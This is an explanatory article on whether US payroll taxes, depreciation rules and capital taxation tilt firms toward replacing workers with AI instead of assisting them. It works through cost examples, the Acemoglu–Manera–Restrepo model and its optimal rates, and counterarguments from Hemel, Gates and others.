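# Do payroll taxes steer firms toward replacing workers with AI rather than assisting them?

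## How payroll taxes enter a firm's choice between a worker and AI

A payroll tax is a tax or social insurance contribution on wages. Employers, employees or both pay it, and the money mostly goes to pensions, health care and unemployment benefits. Deloitte's *How AI will reshape employment taxes and public revenues* (2025) puts employment taxes at about 24% of all tax revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and US payroll taxes at about 32% of federal revenue.

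A firm owes payroll tax when it pays a worker for an hour of work, but not when software does the same work. Economists and tax lawyers disagree about whether that difference pushes firms toward automation (replacement), in which AI or a machine does a task in place of a worker, and away from augmentation (assistance), in which AI helps a worker do the task. Unless otherwise noted, "payroll tax" means the employer's part, since that is what a firm pays on top of the wage.

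### What US employers pay

The two main US payroll taxes fund Social Security, which pays pensions and disability benefits, and Medicare, the health insurance programme mainly for older people. The employer and the employee each pay 6.2% of wages for Social Security and 1.45% for Medicare, according to *Topic no. 751, Social Security and Medicare withholding rates* from the IRS, the federal tax agency. The Social Security Administration's *2026 Cost-of-Living Adjustment (COLA) Fact Sheet* gives the combined rate as 7.65% each. A worker on $60,000 a year therefore costs the employer $64,590 before any benefits.

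Employers owe Social Security tax only on wages up to a yearly cap. The cap is $184,500 for 2026, so an employer owes at most $11,439 in Social Security tax per worker, according to the Social Security Administration's *Automatic Determinations*. According to Blake (2026), in *Social Security change will see workers pay $484 more in 2027*, the cap will rise to $192,300 in 2027 with the rates unchanged, which raises the maximum to $11,922.60. Medicare tax has no cap. Highly paid employees owe another 0.9% for Medicare, which employers do not match.

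The cap matters for AI because the tax on one more hour of work depends on whether the worker's pay for the year has passed it. An hour of a clerk's time carries the full 7.65%, while an hour from a software engineer who earns $300,000 carries only 1.45% once the engineer's pay passes the cap. If the firm eliminates the engineer's job, it saves $15,789 in tax, about 5.3% of the salary. The payroll tax is therefore a larger share of ordinary wages than of pay for some of the expensive work that AI companies most want their products to do.

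Employers also pay a federal unemployment tax that is almost a fixed amount per worker. The IRS's *Topic no. 759, Form 940, Employers Annual Federal Unemployment (FUTA) Tax Return* gives the rate as 6.0% on the first $7,000 of each worker's wages, less a credit of up to 5.4% for employers who pay into state unemployment funds. With the full credit, the tax comes to $42 a year per worker. A firm that halves a full-time worker's hours still owes the full $42, so it avoids the tax only by doing without the worker. States also charge their own unemployment taxes, with different wage limits.

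### The wedge, and who ends up paying

The employer's 7.65% payroll tax is one part of the labour tax wedge, the gap between what a worker costs the employer and what the worker takes home after taxes. On $1,000 in wages, the employer pays $1,076.50. The worker pays $76.50 in payroll tax and, say, $100 in income tax, and keeps $823.50. The wedge is $253, or about 23.5% of what the employer paid.

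The law determines who sends a payroll tax to the government, but not who bears its cost, which economists call the incidence of the tax. Suppose a worker's time costs a firm $1,000 and the government introduces a 7.65% employer tax. If the wage stays the same, the firm's cost rises to $1,076.50 and the firm bears the whole tax. If the wage falls to $928.94 over the following years, perhaps because the firm skips some pay rises, the $71.06 tax brings the firm's cost back to $1,000 and the worker bears the whole tax. The share of the tax that employers shift to workers through lower pay is called the pass-through to wages. The tax raises the cost of a worker relative to software by its full amount when pass-through is zero, and not at all when it is 100%.

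Freelancers show why the legal split of payroll tax between firm and worker can mislead. A firm that hires a freelancer pays no payroll tax, but the freelancer owes both halves, 15.3% in total, and will probably want a higher fee as a result.

The arithmetic that follows assumes zero pass-through, meaning fixed wages. That is the assumption most favourable to the idea that payroll taxes drive automation.

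### What $1,000 buys after tax

A US company also pays a 21% federal tax on its profits, and the rules on what it can deduct could affect its choice between a worker and AI. The statute, printed in GovInfo's *§ 162. Trade or business expenses*, lets the company deduct ordinary and necessary business expenses, including reasonable salaries and rental payments. The company can also deduct its share of payroll taxes, as the IRS explains in its guide for small businesses.

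An AI subscription gets nearly the same treatment. Because the firm pays for access and owns nothing, it can generally deduct the payments as it makes or incurs them, much like rent or a service fee, according to *How Businesses Deduct Software Costs for Tax Purposes*, a guide from the accounting firm Sensiba. If it pays for several years ahead, it may have to spread the deduction over those years. In January 2025, the Treasury similarly classified cloud transactions entirely as services. Those rules apply to international tax provisions, though, and Grant Thornton's *IRS provides important clarity for cloud transactions* notes that the IRS was asking for comments on whether to extend them to the rest of the tax code.

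A business generally has to depreciate a machine, deducting part of its cost each year rather than the whole cost in the year of purchase, according to the IRS. The IRS schedule for a computer is ordinarily five years. Under expensing, which is an exception to this rule, the firm deducts the full cost from taxable profit in the year of the investment. The US version is called "100% bonus depreciation". The allowance was 100% until the end of 2022, then fell by 20 percentage points a year to 40% at the start of 2025 (IRS, 2026). The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 made 100% permanent for eligible property that a business acquired after January 19, 2025, and the IRS (2026) issued guidance on it in January 2026.

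With expensing in place, a profitable company that spends $1,000 in each of the three ways faces these bills:

| $1,000 spent on | Payroll tax | Deduction this year | Profit tax saved | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | $76.50 | $1,076.50 | $226.07 | $850.43 |
| AI subscription | $0 | $1,000 | $210 | $790 |
| The firm's own equipment | $0 | $1,000 | $210 | $790 |

After the deduction, wages cost about $60 more, but the gap is still 7.65% because the deduction reduces every bill by the same 21%. The profit tax can therefore be left out of the comparison, and the payroll tax is the main difference left for the employer. A loss-making company has to wait for its deductions, but the delay applies to all three.

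Without expensing, firms deducted the cost of equipment over several years, and the delay made the deductions worth less. If a firm deducted the $1,000 in five equal yearly parts, starting at once, and money earned 5% a year, the equipment would cost about $809 after tax rather than $790. So depreciation used to offset roughly a third of the payroll tax gap, and expensing removed that offset.

The effective tax rate on capital is the share of an investment's return that all taxes together take, after deductions and credits. The profit tax adds roughly nothing to that rate when a company buys equipment with its own money and deducts the full cost immediately. The deduction saves the company 21% of the cost at the start, and the tax later takes 21% of what the machine earns, so the company's percentage return is the same as it would be with no profit tax.

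Borrowing to buy a machine, however, can give a firm a tax advantage over hiring. *The Oligarchy Virus*, an advocacy essay about the 2023 rules, compares a worker with a robot that costs the same $100,000 a year over five years, including interest. The robot's buyer could deduct about $375,000 in the first year, saving $78,750 in tax, although total deductions over the five years were the same for both. The essay concludes that the law tilts employers toward machines. That is right for a firm that buys on credit, because it deducts money it has not yet paid as well as the interest (though some firms face a limit on the interest). It is much less clear for a firm that pays cash, because it deducts its spending when it spends, as it does with wages. A firm that rents AI by the month gets no such advantage directly, but the data centre's owner does and may pass it on through lower prices.

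Sales tax can narrow this gap, because a business counts any sales tax it pays on a service or machine as part of the cost. In a state that charged 6% on software, a $1,000 subscription would cost $1,060, against $1,076.50 for $1,000 in wages plus payroll tax. The gap would shrink from $76.50 to $16.50.

### Worker, worker with AI, or AI alone

A firm can usually employ a worker without AI, employ a worker assisted by AI, or use AI alone. The payroll tax affects the choice between each pair of these options differently.

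Suppose a task takes a worker ten hours at $30 an hour. With $20 of AI, the worker can finish it in five hours. AI can also do the whole task alone for $175, including any checking and correction. Suppose also that all three methods produce equally good work and that the firm saves the wages for hours it no longer needs. For salaried staff, this means the firm has other work for them or employs fewer people.

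| Way of doing the task | Cost without payroll tax | Cost with 7.65% payroll tax |
|---|---|---|
| Worker alone, 10 hours | $300.00 | $322.95 |
| Worker with AI, 5 hours plus $20 | $170.00 | $181.48 |
| AI alone | $175.00 | $175.00 |

Without the tax, the firm would keep the worker and add AI, since that has the lowest cost at $170. With the tax, this option costs $181.48, so the firm saves $6.48 by dropping the worker, even though doing so costs $5 more before tax. Economists call a weaker version of this "so-so automation", which displaces workers while cutting costs or raising productivity only slightly. Some of them propose discouraging it with an automation tax, which would apply to the use of machines or software in tasks that workers could do, rather than to capital in general.

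The tax changed the firm's choice only because the two costs were already close. With or without the tax, the firm would have replaced the worker if AI alone had cost $165 and kept the worker if it had cost $190. The tax affects the choice only when AI alone costs between $170 and $181.48, and a task in that range is a marginal task.

The width of the band follows a simple rule. Write *w* for the hourly wage, *h* for the hours the worker still puts in with AI's help, *a* for the cost of that help, *r* for the cost of AI alone and *t* for the tax rate. The tax flips the choice from assistance to replacement when

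*wh* + *a* < *r* < *wh*(1 + *t*) + *a*

The band is therefore *t* × *w* × *h* wide, which is the tax on the wages that remain. Here that is 7.65% of $150, or $11.48. Better assisting tools would narrow the band by reducing the worker's hours. If the worker needed only one hour, the band would be $2.30 wide.

In the example, assistance and replacement cost the same when the tax on $150 of wages is $5, a rate of about 3.3%. Once a worker's pay has passed the Social Security cap, the employer's rate on further hours is 1.45%, so assistance would be cheaper at the same proportions. Assistance would also be cheaper if lower wages offset more than about 56% of the 7.65% tax, because the firm's extra cost would then fall below $5.

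The tax also gives firms a reason to use AI to assist workers rather than not use it at all. Assistance saves five hours of work, and each saved hour carries tax. Moving from the worker alone to the worker with AI saves the firm $130 without the tax and $141.48 with it. Without the tax, the firm would not buy an assisting tool that cost $155 for this task, because five hours of work cost only $150. With the tax, those hours cost $161.48, so the firm would buy it. The payroll tax therefore encourages any use of AI that reduces paid hours, but in this case it encourages replacement about twice as much as assistance because replacement saves twice as many hours. Whether a firm ends up with more or less assistance depends on how its tasks were done to begin with.

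### Where the disagreement lies

Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo argue that the US taxes labour so much more heavily than software and equipment (25.5% against 5%) that firms automate tasks machines do no better than people. MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) summarises their work. The law professor Daniel Hemel, in *Does the Tax Code Favor Robots?* (2019), calls claims that the tax code favours robots "dubious". In *The future of tax policy* (2026), the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood argue that once AI has cut the demand for human work, the main burden of taxation should move off labour, but not onto AI that firms use as productive capital.

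The positions differ partly on who bears the tax. If workers bear most of it through lower wages, the $322.95 and $181.48 in the example are too high, and the first position is much weaker, at least regarding the payroll tax.

They also differ on how strongly firms respond to the cost of labour. Economists measure this response with the labour demand elasticity, the percentage change in employment when the cost of labour rises by 1%. An elasticity of −0.5 would mean that a 7.65% rise in cost cuts employment by a little under 4%. The elasticity alone cannot show that machines took the jobs, since a firm with higher costs may also raise its prices and sell less, or send work abroad. The effect on automation depends on how many tasks are close enough in cost between a worker and a machine for a few per cent to change the firm's choice, and payroll records don't list those tasks.

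AI may differ from the machines in the older studies. Hemel asks whether a robot is capital or embedded labour, the stored-up work of the people who made it, whose wages have already been subject to payroll tax. A firm also keeps a factory robot for years, whereas it can start an AI subscription one month and cancel it the next, which could make firms quicker to react to small differences in cost. But the price of having AI do a given task may also fall fast. If the cost of AI alone in the example dropped from $200 to $100 within a year or two, it would pass through the range between $181.48 and $170 within weeks or months, and the tax would have brought the replacement forward by about that long.

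## The case that taxes push firms to automate too much

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) made the most detailed version of this case in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, and most people who now apply it to AI use their numbers. They modelled how firms divide work between people and machines, measured how heavily US taxes fall on each, and worked out which rates would serve households best. They concluded that the US taxes labour too much and capital too little, which leads to too much automation and too few jobs. The paper came out before chatbots spread, so the machines it covers are mainly robots, software and other equipment.

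### How a tax moves tasks from people to machines

The model treats production as a long list of tasks, each of which a worker or a machine can do. Write *ψ*(*x*) for labour's relative productivity in task *x*, meaning the number of machine hours that one hour of a worker's time replaces. Suppose a firm pays a wage of *w* an hour, payroll tax on it at rate *τ*, and *r* to rent a machine for an hour. To get a machine hour's worth of work out of a person, the firm has to spend *w*(1 + *τ*)/*ψ*(*x*). It therefore gives the task to the machine when

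*r* < *w*(1 + *τ*)/*ψ*(*x*)

Acemoglu and colleagues rank the tasks in order of increasing *ψ*, from those that suit machines best to those that suit people best. Machines do every task before a threshold and people do every task after it. At the threshold, machines and people cost the same, so *ψ* = *w*(1 + *τ*)/*r*.

If a worker earns $30 an hour and a machine rents for $10 an hour, then without the tax a firm saves money by automating any task in which the worker does less in an hour than the machine does in three. The employer's 7.65% payroll tax raises that cut-off to 3.23 hours, so the firm also automates tasks in which the worker does as much in an hour as the machine does in 3 to 3.23 hours.

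The number of tasks in that gap depends on how steeply *ψ* rises. Nobody has a list of *ψ* values for real tasks, so Acemoglu and colleagues assumed a smooth curve. They chose its steepness to match an estimate by Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, who found that a 10% fall in the cost of using capital lowers the labour share by 0.83 to 1.67 percentage points in the long run. On that curve, if wages and machine rents did not change, a 7.65% tax would move the threshold about 3.5% further along the model's list of tasks.

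The formula with *w*(1 + *τ*) simplifies the paper's model, in which workers pay the labour tax out of their wages and firms consider only the wage. A higher tax still leads to more automation, because some people work less when their take-home pay falls, and firms then have to raise wages to attract workers. If people worked the same hours regardless of take-home pay, the tax would fall entirely on workers and cause no automation.

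### Why automating a marginal task does harm

Firms in the model automate only when it is profitable, but they can still automate too much because a worker costs the firm more than society gives up when that person works.

Suppose an hour-long task costs a firm $40 whether a worker or a machine does it. Taxes take a quarter of the $40, so the worker keeps $30 but would have accepted as little as $25.50. Giving the task to the machine saves the firm nothing, but if the worker finds no other work, the government loses $10 and the worker loses $4.50. The machine's owner pays a little tax on its return, so society loses almost $14.50 for every hour of work the machine takes over.

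But many displaced workers find other work. In the model, automation lowers the wage slightly, other tasks absorb some of the displaced hours, and the rest disappear. If a quarter of the hours disappeared, the average loss would be about $3.60 per automated hour. A machine that cost $39.50 would save the firm 50 cents, so the loss would still exceed the saving. A machine that cost $20 would save $20, which is more than the loss even if the worker never worked again.

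Automating a marginal task, where a machine costs about as much as a worker, saves almost nothing, yet it displaces just as many people as automating a task where the machine is far cheaper. This is known as so-so automation. Cutting automation back slightly therefore has what the paper calls a "second-order" cost, because the lost savings are close to zero, and a "first-order" benefit, because employment was too low to begin with.

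The $4.50 in the example represents a labour market imperfection. In a textbook market, the wage falls until the last person hired is indifferent between the job and free time, and so would lose nothing if the job went. In real labour markets, workers often bargain for more than this, or firms pay more to keep staff motivated. Acemoglu and colleagues estimated the gap at 15%, based on studies in which people who lost their jobs permanently earned 5% to 25% less.

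Like a tax, the imperfection keeps the number of jobs too low, even when the government takes nothing. That is why the paper recommends a lower tax on labour than on capital. But even with the imperfection set to zero, US tax rates in the 2010s were too high on labour and too low on capital.

### What the taxes come to

For labour, Acemoglu and colleagues arrive at 25.5% of what a worker costs the employer. This is close to the labour tax wedge, with an addition for benefits. It has three ingredients:

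- payroll tax at 15.3% of salary, which covers both the employer's and the employee's halves
- income tax at about 10% of salary, the average for people below the top 5% of earners
- about 3 percentage points for benefits such as health insurance, because studies suggest that workers value a dollar of benefits at only 65 cents

Payroll tax applies only to salary, so it contributes about 14 of the 25.5 points. The employer's half is about 7 points, a little over a quarter of the total. Workers therefore pay most of the 25.5%, and abolishing the employer's payroll tax would remove a small part of the bias the paper describes.

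Acemoglu and colleagues used the full 15.3% payroll tax rate because most jobs at risk of automation were in the middle of the pay range, below the Social Security cap. That rate fits less well when AI competes with people who earn more than the cap. They get a very similar total tax rate on labour using the average payroll tax across all earners, about 10%, and the average income tax, 14.6%, but payroll tax then makes up a smaller share of the total.

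They also report a higher figure, 33.5%, which includes the benefits people lose when they work. Each person out of work cost the government about $4,900 a year in social spending between 2010 and 2016, roughly 8% of average pay, so the government saves that much when someone takes a job, on top of the tax it collects.

For capital, they compared the return an investment must earn before tax with the return investors keep after tax. They did this separately for each type of asset, for businesses that pay corporate tax and those whose owners pay the tax instead, and for investments funded with shares or debt, then averaged the results. The effective tax rate on software and equipment fell from about 20% in 2000 to about 10% in the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 tax reform. More generous depreciation deductions account for about half of the decline.

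In their formulas, full expensing leaves only the tax that shareholders themselves pay on an investment funded with shareholders' money. If the company borrows instead, the tax rate can be negative.

The 5% figure relied on two parts of the 2017 law, the cut in the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% and 100% bonus depreciation. Only the rate cut was permanent, as the Tax Policy Center's *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions* (2025) explains. The 2025 act has since restored 100% bonus depreciation, and the MIT Stone Center still uses the 5% figure. The figure also assumes that firms expect current tax rules to last, which fits the law better now than in 2018, when 100% bonus depreciation had an end date.

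However, the 25.5% labour rate is a share of everything the firm pays for a worker, while the 5% capital rate is a share of only the investors' return, after the cost of wear and ageing. This makes a large difference for software, which loses about a quarter of its value each year in the paper's data. Suppose investors want 4% after tax on $1,000 of software. The firm has to cover $250 of lost value, $40 of return and, at a 5% rate, about $2 of tax, or $292 in all. Raising the rate to 26.65% would increase the tax to about $14.50 and the total to about $304.50, which is only 4% more. For technology that ages this fast, changes to the labour tax affect the comparison between worker and machine much more than changes to the capital tax do.

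### The optimal rates, and where the 4% comes from

The next step was to ask which tax rates would raise the same revenue with the least harm. The usual answer in economics is to put lower taxes on whatever people would cut back most in response. Acemoglu and colleagues measure this response with two supply elasticities. If workers keep 1% more of each dollar they earn, they supply 0.7% more labour, and if savers keep 1% more of their return, they supply 0.65% more capital. In the paper's formulas, with these numbers put in, the best rates satisfy

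capital rate / (1 − capital rate) = *m* / 0.65

labour rate / (1 − labour rate) = *m* / 0.7 − 0.15 × (1 − *m*)

Here *m* reflects how much revenue the government needs, and it rises until the budget balances. The paper's results imply a value of about 0.236. The first line then comes to 0.363, which gives a capital tax of 26.65%, and the second comes to 0.223, which gives a labour tax of 18.22%. The last term in the second line, the 15% labour market imperfection, accounts for most of the difference between the two rates. Without it, both would be around 20%.

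Moving from the 2010s system (25.5% on labour and 10% on capital) to these rates would raise employment by 4.02% and the labour share by 0.78 percentage points. In the model, the lower labour tax lets workers keep 81.8 cents of each dollar instead of 74.5 cents, almost 10% more. Wages before tax fall by between 3% and 4%, because the higher capital tax leaves workers with less equipment and because more people are looking for work. Take-home pay therefore rises by nearly 6%, which increases work by about 4% at a labour supply elasticity of 0.7.

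So the extra jobs come from people choosing to work more when work pays better. Less automation helps keep wages up as they do, but the paper doesn't estimate how many jobs firms would stop automating if the payroll tax went away. At the conference where the three economists presented the paper, Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, said he was disappointed that it lacked more direct evidence on how relative taxes affect automation.

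The gain in living standards, equivalent to a 0.38% rise in consumption, is much smaller than the gain in jobs because many of the people who take the extra jobs give up free time they valued almost as much as the pay.

### The automation tax

Acemoglu and colleagues find that a government has no reason to tax automation if it sets its other taxes at their optimal rates. Employment is then at the right level, and firms that compare costs make the right choices about automation. An automation tax is useful when a government can't or won't change the other rates.

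With labour taxed at 25.5% and capital at 10%, the best automation tax in the model is 10.15%. Firms would then automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than 10.15%. Employment would rise by 1.14% and the labour share by 1.93 percentage points, while output after depreciation would fall by 0.1%. The gain in living standards would be small, equal to 0.09% of consumption.

A firm might have a choice between paying $181.48, including payroll tax, for a worker with AI to do a task and buying AI that does the whole task alone. Under this rule, it would replace the worker only if the AI cost less than about $163. If the AI cost $165, the firm would choose it even without a payroll tax, because the worker with AI would then cost $170. The automation tax would prevent this by design, because it also offsets the worker's income tax and the labour market imperfection.

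When a government can't cut labour taxes, the best policy in the model combines a 12.9% automation tax with a slightly lower capital tax, 8.39% instead of 10%. The lower capital tax makes machines cheaper in tasks they already do, which lowers the price of the finished product and raises demand for the people who do the remaining tasks. The automation tax applies only when machines take on new tasks, because that is when they displace workers.

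To apply an automation tax, officials would need to know which tasks are marginal. The economist Lawrence Katz, who commented on the paper, doubted that they could. Acemoglu agreed in the discussion that how to make the tax practical needed more thought, and said that if it wasn't workable, the government should reduce the subsidy to capital and cut payroll taxes.

### The cost of a job

The most often quoted figures come from a comparison of past tax cuts. Acemoglu and colleagues started with the tax system of 2000, which taxed capital at 20%, and simulated the cuts that lowered the rate to 10% by the mid-2010s. In the model, these cuts reduced government revenue by 10.49%. The researchers then looked for other ways to give up the same amount of revenue.

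| Change from the 2000 system | Change in employment | Lost revenue per extra job |
|---|---|---|
| Capital tax cut from 20% to 10% | +1.01% | $162,851 |
| Labour tax cut from 25.5% to 21.09% | +3.56% | $45,954 |
| Capital tax cut to 8.58%, with an 11.42% automation tax | +2.43% | $67,316 |
| Labour tax cut to 18.22%, capital tax raised to 26.65% | +5.06% | $32,378 |

All four options cost the same in total, so the cost per job depends only on how many jobs each one creates. A cut in the labour tax creates three and a half times as many jobs as the cuts in the capital tax did. Lower capital taxes encourage investment, which raises wages and brings more people into work, but they also lead firms to automate more tasks, which displaces some of the people the investment would have helped. A labour tax cut leads firms to automate fewer tasks.

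These jobs are simulated, so the comparison depends on how accurate the model is. The model has a single type of capital, so it applies the tax rate on software and equipment to buildings as well. In the model, saving also responds fairly weakly to capital taxes, so a tax cut brings in less new capital than it would with a stronger response.

### Which assumptions matter most

The response of savers is the assumption that other economists questioned most. Acemoglu and colleagues took 0.65 from studies of wealth taxes, mostly in small European countries, while many economists think capital is far more mobile than that. If savers respond strongly enough, a tax on capital mostly drives capital away. In the working-paper version, Acemoglu and colleagues tried out several alternatives:

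| Assumption | Optimal labour tax | Optimal capital tax | Employment gain from optimal taxes | Best automation tax if other taxes stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 18.22% | 26.65% | 4.02% | 10.15% |
| Capital supply elasticity of 1 instead of 0.65 | 20.97% | 20.83% | 2.18% | 6.76% |
| Capital markets have a 15% imperfection too | 20.23% | 21.98% | 2.98% | 5.59% |
| Lost welfare benefits count as a tax on work | 23.98% | 31.20% | 6.07% | 12.13% |
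| Workers get more education when work pays better | 16.90% | 29.21% | 5.73% | 12.53% |
| Machines also help workers within their tasks | 18.22% | 26.65% | 3.96% | 6.53% |

Labour is overtaxed in every row, but the size of the problem varies almost threefold. The results also changed considerably while the paper was being written. An earlier draft put the optimal tax rates at 9% for labour and 22% for capital, and the employment gain at 6.5%, according to Brookings' *Does the US tax code favor automation?* (2020).

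The last row is the most relevant to AI. In the main version of the model, either a person or a machine does each task, and machines don't help workers do theirs. When machines can also assist workers, the best automation tax falls by about a third, and the increase in employment from the tax falls from 1.14% to 0.62%. Even then, firms in the model can't choose between giving a worker AI and using AI instead of the worker, because the tools always take the same share of the worker's task.

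### What developers build

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that taxes may also influence which tools get developed. In an extension of their model, technology companies choose between developing tools that automate tasks and developing tools that make workers more productive or create new tasks for them. Effort spent on one kind leaves less for the other. The companies earn a share of what their customers produce, so they build what customers will buy. If the tax code makes firms more eager to automate, developers make more automation tools.

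If low capital taxes have already steered decades of research towards automation, correcting the taxes would still leave firms with few good tools for assisting workers. Acemoglu and colleagues compare this to climate policy, where a carbon tax may not be enough if clean technology has fallen far behind, and subsidies for it may also be needed. They leave measuring the effect to future research, and the paper does not show that tax rates have changed what developers build.

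The MIT Stone Center now applies the point to AI. It argues that excessive demand for automation crowds out technology that would help workers, though it also blames the vision of the industry's leaders. *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) includes tax reform among nine policies to correct underinvestment in such technology, alongside antitrust enforcement and protection for workers' expertise. According to AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans thinks the idea of steering AI this way contradicts itself.

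The effect is probably weaker for AI than for industrial robots. A welding robot can only replace a welder's work, but the same language model can draft replies for a customer service agent or answer customers directly. Taxes could still influence which products developers build around the model and how much effort they put into making it work without supervision.

### Gates and the robot that pays payroll tax

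Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates is the best-known supporter of the view that taxes favour machines. In a 2017 interview (transcript in World Economic Forum, 2017), he pointed out that a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work pays income tax and Social Security tax, and suggested taxing a robot that does the same job "at a similar level". Matching payroll tax alone, including both the employer's and the worker's halves, would mean taxing the robot $7,650 a year.

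Gates returned to the idea in an August 2026 essay, proposing a tax on robots and on AI tokens, the small units of text that AI companies use to measure and charge for use. He argued that an employer pays payroll tax on a worker but can usually write off a robot immediately, according to Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*. He is right about payroll tax, but his point about write-offs is weaker because a firm can also deduct wages immediately.

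Acemoglu and colleagues think an automation tax would make the economy work slightly better. Gates accepts that it would make the economy less efficient, but says that society can "afford a little inefficiency as the price for keeping people employed". He would spend the revenue on retraining and a stronger safety net. Acemoglu and colleagues want to tax only marginal automation and leave machines alone where they are clearly better, while Gates wants a general tax that spares beneficial uses such as cheaper medicine and education.

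Gates (2026), in *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates*, worries about a worker earning $20 an hour who loses a job to a robot that costs $10 an hour. The employer's 7.65% payroll tax raises the worker's hourly cost to $21.53. Abolishing the tax would lower that cost to $20, and taxing the robot at the same rate would raise its cost to $10.77. The firm would choose the robot in every case. To save the job, a tax on the robot would have to more than double its cost.

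A token tax could do more where assisting a worker and replacing one cost about the same. In the earlier example, the firm can pay $161.48 for a worker's time plus $20 for AI to assist, or $175 for AI alone. If the whole $175 goes on tokens, a tax of just over 4% on tokens would make assistance the cheaper choice again, because replacing the worker uses almost nine times as many tokens as assisting one. The tax would also make assistance more expensive compared with using no AI, so some firms that would have given their workers an AI tool would not.

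## The case that the tax code does not favour machines

Hemel was answering an argument, already common in law reviews and newspapers, that US tax law favours robots because it favours capital and robots are capital. Hemel disputes both premises and the reasoning that links them to what firms do. Think tanks that oppose new taxes on AI have since added arguments about investment, and the economists who commented on the 2020 paper questioned some of its measurements.

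### Favoured compared with what?

Whether the tax on capital is low depends on what it should be, and tax scholars usually use either an income tax or a consumption tax as the baseline. An income tax applies to everything a person gains in a year, including the return on savings, while a consumption tax applies to what a person spends in a year.

Hemel compares the two using a pair of workers, Bart and Lisa, who each earn $1,000 this year (amounts multiplied by 100). Bart spends his pay at once, while Lisa saves hers for a year at a 10% return. The tax rate is 40%.

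Under the income tax, both pay $400 on their wages. Bart spends the remaining $600, while Lisa invests hers, earns $60, pays $24 of that in tax and has $636 to spend. Under the consumption tax, Lisa owes nothing this year because she spends nothing. Her $1,000 grows to $1,100, she pays 40% when she spends it, and she keeps $660. A third system, closer to the American one, taxes wages at 40% but the return to saving at only 20%.

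| Tax system | Bart spends this year | Lisa spends next year | Lisa's return after tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax of 40% | $600 | $636 | 6% |
| 40% on wages, 20% on returns | $600 | $648 | 8% |
| Consumption tax of 40% | $600 | $660 | 10% |

In the middle row, Lisa is $12 better off than under the income tax and $12 worse off than under the consumption tax, so the same law favours capital by the first standard and penalises it by the second. A 40% tax on wages alone would also leave her with $660. A payroll tax therefore looks biased to someone who wants an income tax and neutral to someone who wants a consumption tax.

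This is a good answer to anyone who simply points out that capital has the lower rate, but a weaker one to Acemoglu and colleagues, who use neither standard. They call a tax system biased when its rates differ from those that would raise the same revenue with the least loss of welfare. In their formula, the best tax on capital approaches zero, as under a consumption tax, only if savers respond without limit to a change in their return. Their result therefore depends on how strongly savers respond, which is an empirical question.

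The example is also about savers rather than employers. Bart's employer pays $1,000 for his work in all three rows.

### The wages inside a subscription

Hemel's second objection is that a robot is largely the product of other people's labour. In his example, a bar called Moe's Tavern replaces its bartenders with machines. Most of what it pays for them covers design rather than metal and plastic, so the bar has in effect replaced its bartenders with engineers in another city, who also pay tax.

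This could cancel the payroll tax gap if enough of the price of AI were wages. When a worker costs a firm $1,076.50, $76.50 of that, or 7.1%, is employer payroll tax. For a subscription at the same price to contain as much payroll tax, the AI company and its suppliers would have to spend the whole price on staff, with nothing left for electricity, interest or profit. They would also have to pay everyone less than the Social Security cap. If they paid each employee $300,000, payroll tax would be only 5% of staff costs.

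The table shows how much more the payroll tax raises the cost of an ordinary worker than the cost of AI, assuming fixed wages in both places.

| Share of AI's price spent on staff | Tilt if AI staff earn less than the cap | Tilt if AI staff earn $300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.65% | 7.65% |
| 25% | 5.7% | 6.3% |
| 50% | 3.8% | 5.0% |
| 100% | 0% | 2.3% |

Much of the price of AI pays for chips and power. The price of chips also includes wages, but many of the people who make them work in Taiwan and owe no US payroll tax. Payroll tax on the labour that goes into AI therefore narrows the tax gap between workers and AI, perhaps by a quarter, but does not close it.

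Hemel counts all taxes on work, which strengthens the argument. He puts the two halves of payroll tax at 14.21% of what an ordinary worker costs, and the top federal rate on wages, including income tax, at 40.22%. At those rates, the government would collect as much from an AI subscription as from the worker if 35% of the subscription price went to pay people in the top bracket. If the worker also paid 12% income tax, that share would need to be about 63% to match. Hemel makes an exception for founders, whose pay comes mostly as shares and may largely escape income tax.

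This is a reason to doubt that automation will drain the Treasury. It matters less to the bar, which doesn't pay its bartender's income tax and pays the engineers' only if they have won higher salaries to cover it. Still, the main version of the 2020 paper leaves taxed work out of the price of machines, because it assumes that households make them from a stock of goods they start with.

### Does an early deduction make the robot cheaper?

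Supporters of a robot tax often say that a firm can deduct the full cost of a robot immediately but can deduct wages only as it pays them. Hemel uses an example from the legal scholars Abbott and Bogenschneider, in which a robot costs $100,000 and lasts seven years, while a worker earns $100,000 over the same seven years.

Hemel replies that the robot and the worker don't cost the same even before tax. At 10% interest, a firm needs only $69,548.82 today to pay a wage of $14,285.71 at the end of each year for seven years, so the fair comparison is with a robot at that price. A firm with that money can buy the robot and deduct the cost. Or it can put the money into another investment, deduct that, and withdraw the wage each year. The withdrawal is taxable and the wage is deductible, so they cancel out. Either way the firm gets one deduction of $69,548.82 at the start, and tax has no effect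 on which option is cheaper.

The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a think tank that wants higher taxes on large companies and wealthy investors, repeated the original argument in August. Its *What Federal Tax Policy Can Do About AI* (2026) contrasts a $500,000 machine, deducted immediately, with $500,000 in wages, deducted over ten years. But the wages are also paid over ten years, so at 5% interest they cost only about $386,000 in today's money. The machine is about $114,000 more expensive before any tax, and its deduction comes earlier because the payment does.

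Hemel's proof assumes that the firm can also deduct the alternative investment. It can't deduct money it leaves in the bank, and it owes tax on the interest. With a 21% profit tax, the robot would cost about $54,940 after its deduction, while the firm would have to set aside about $58,960 to pay the worker's wages after deducting them. The robot's advantage would be around 7%, or 4% at a 5% interest rate. As noted earlier, borrowing has a similar effect. Hemel is right about a firm that invests its shareholders' money and expects the same return from every project.

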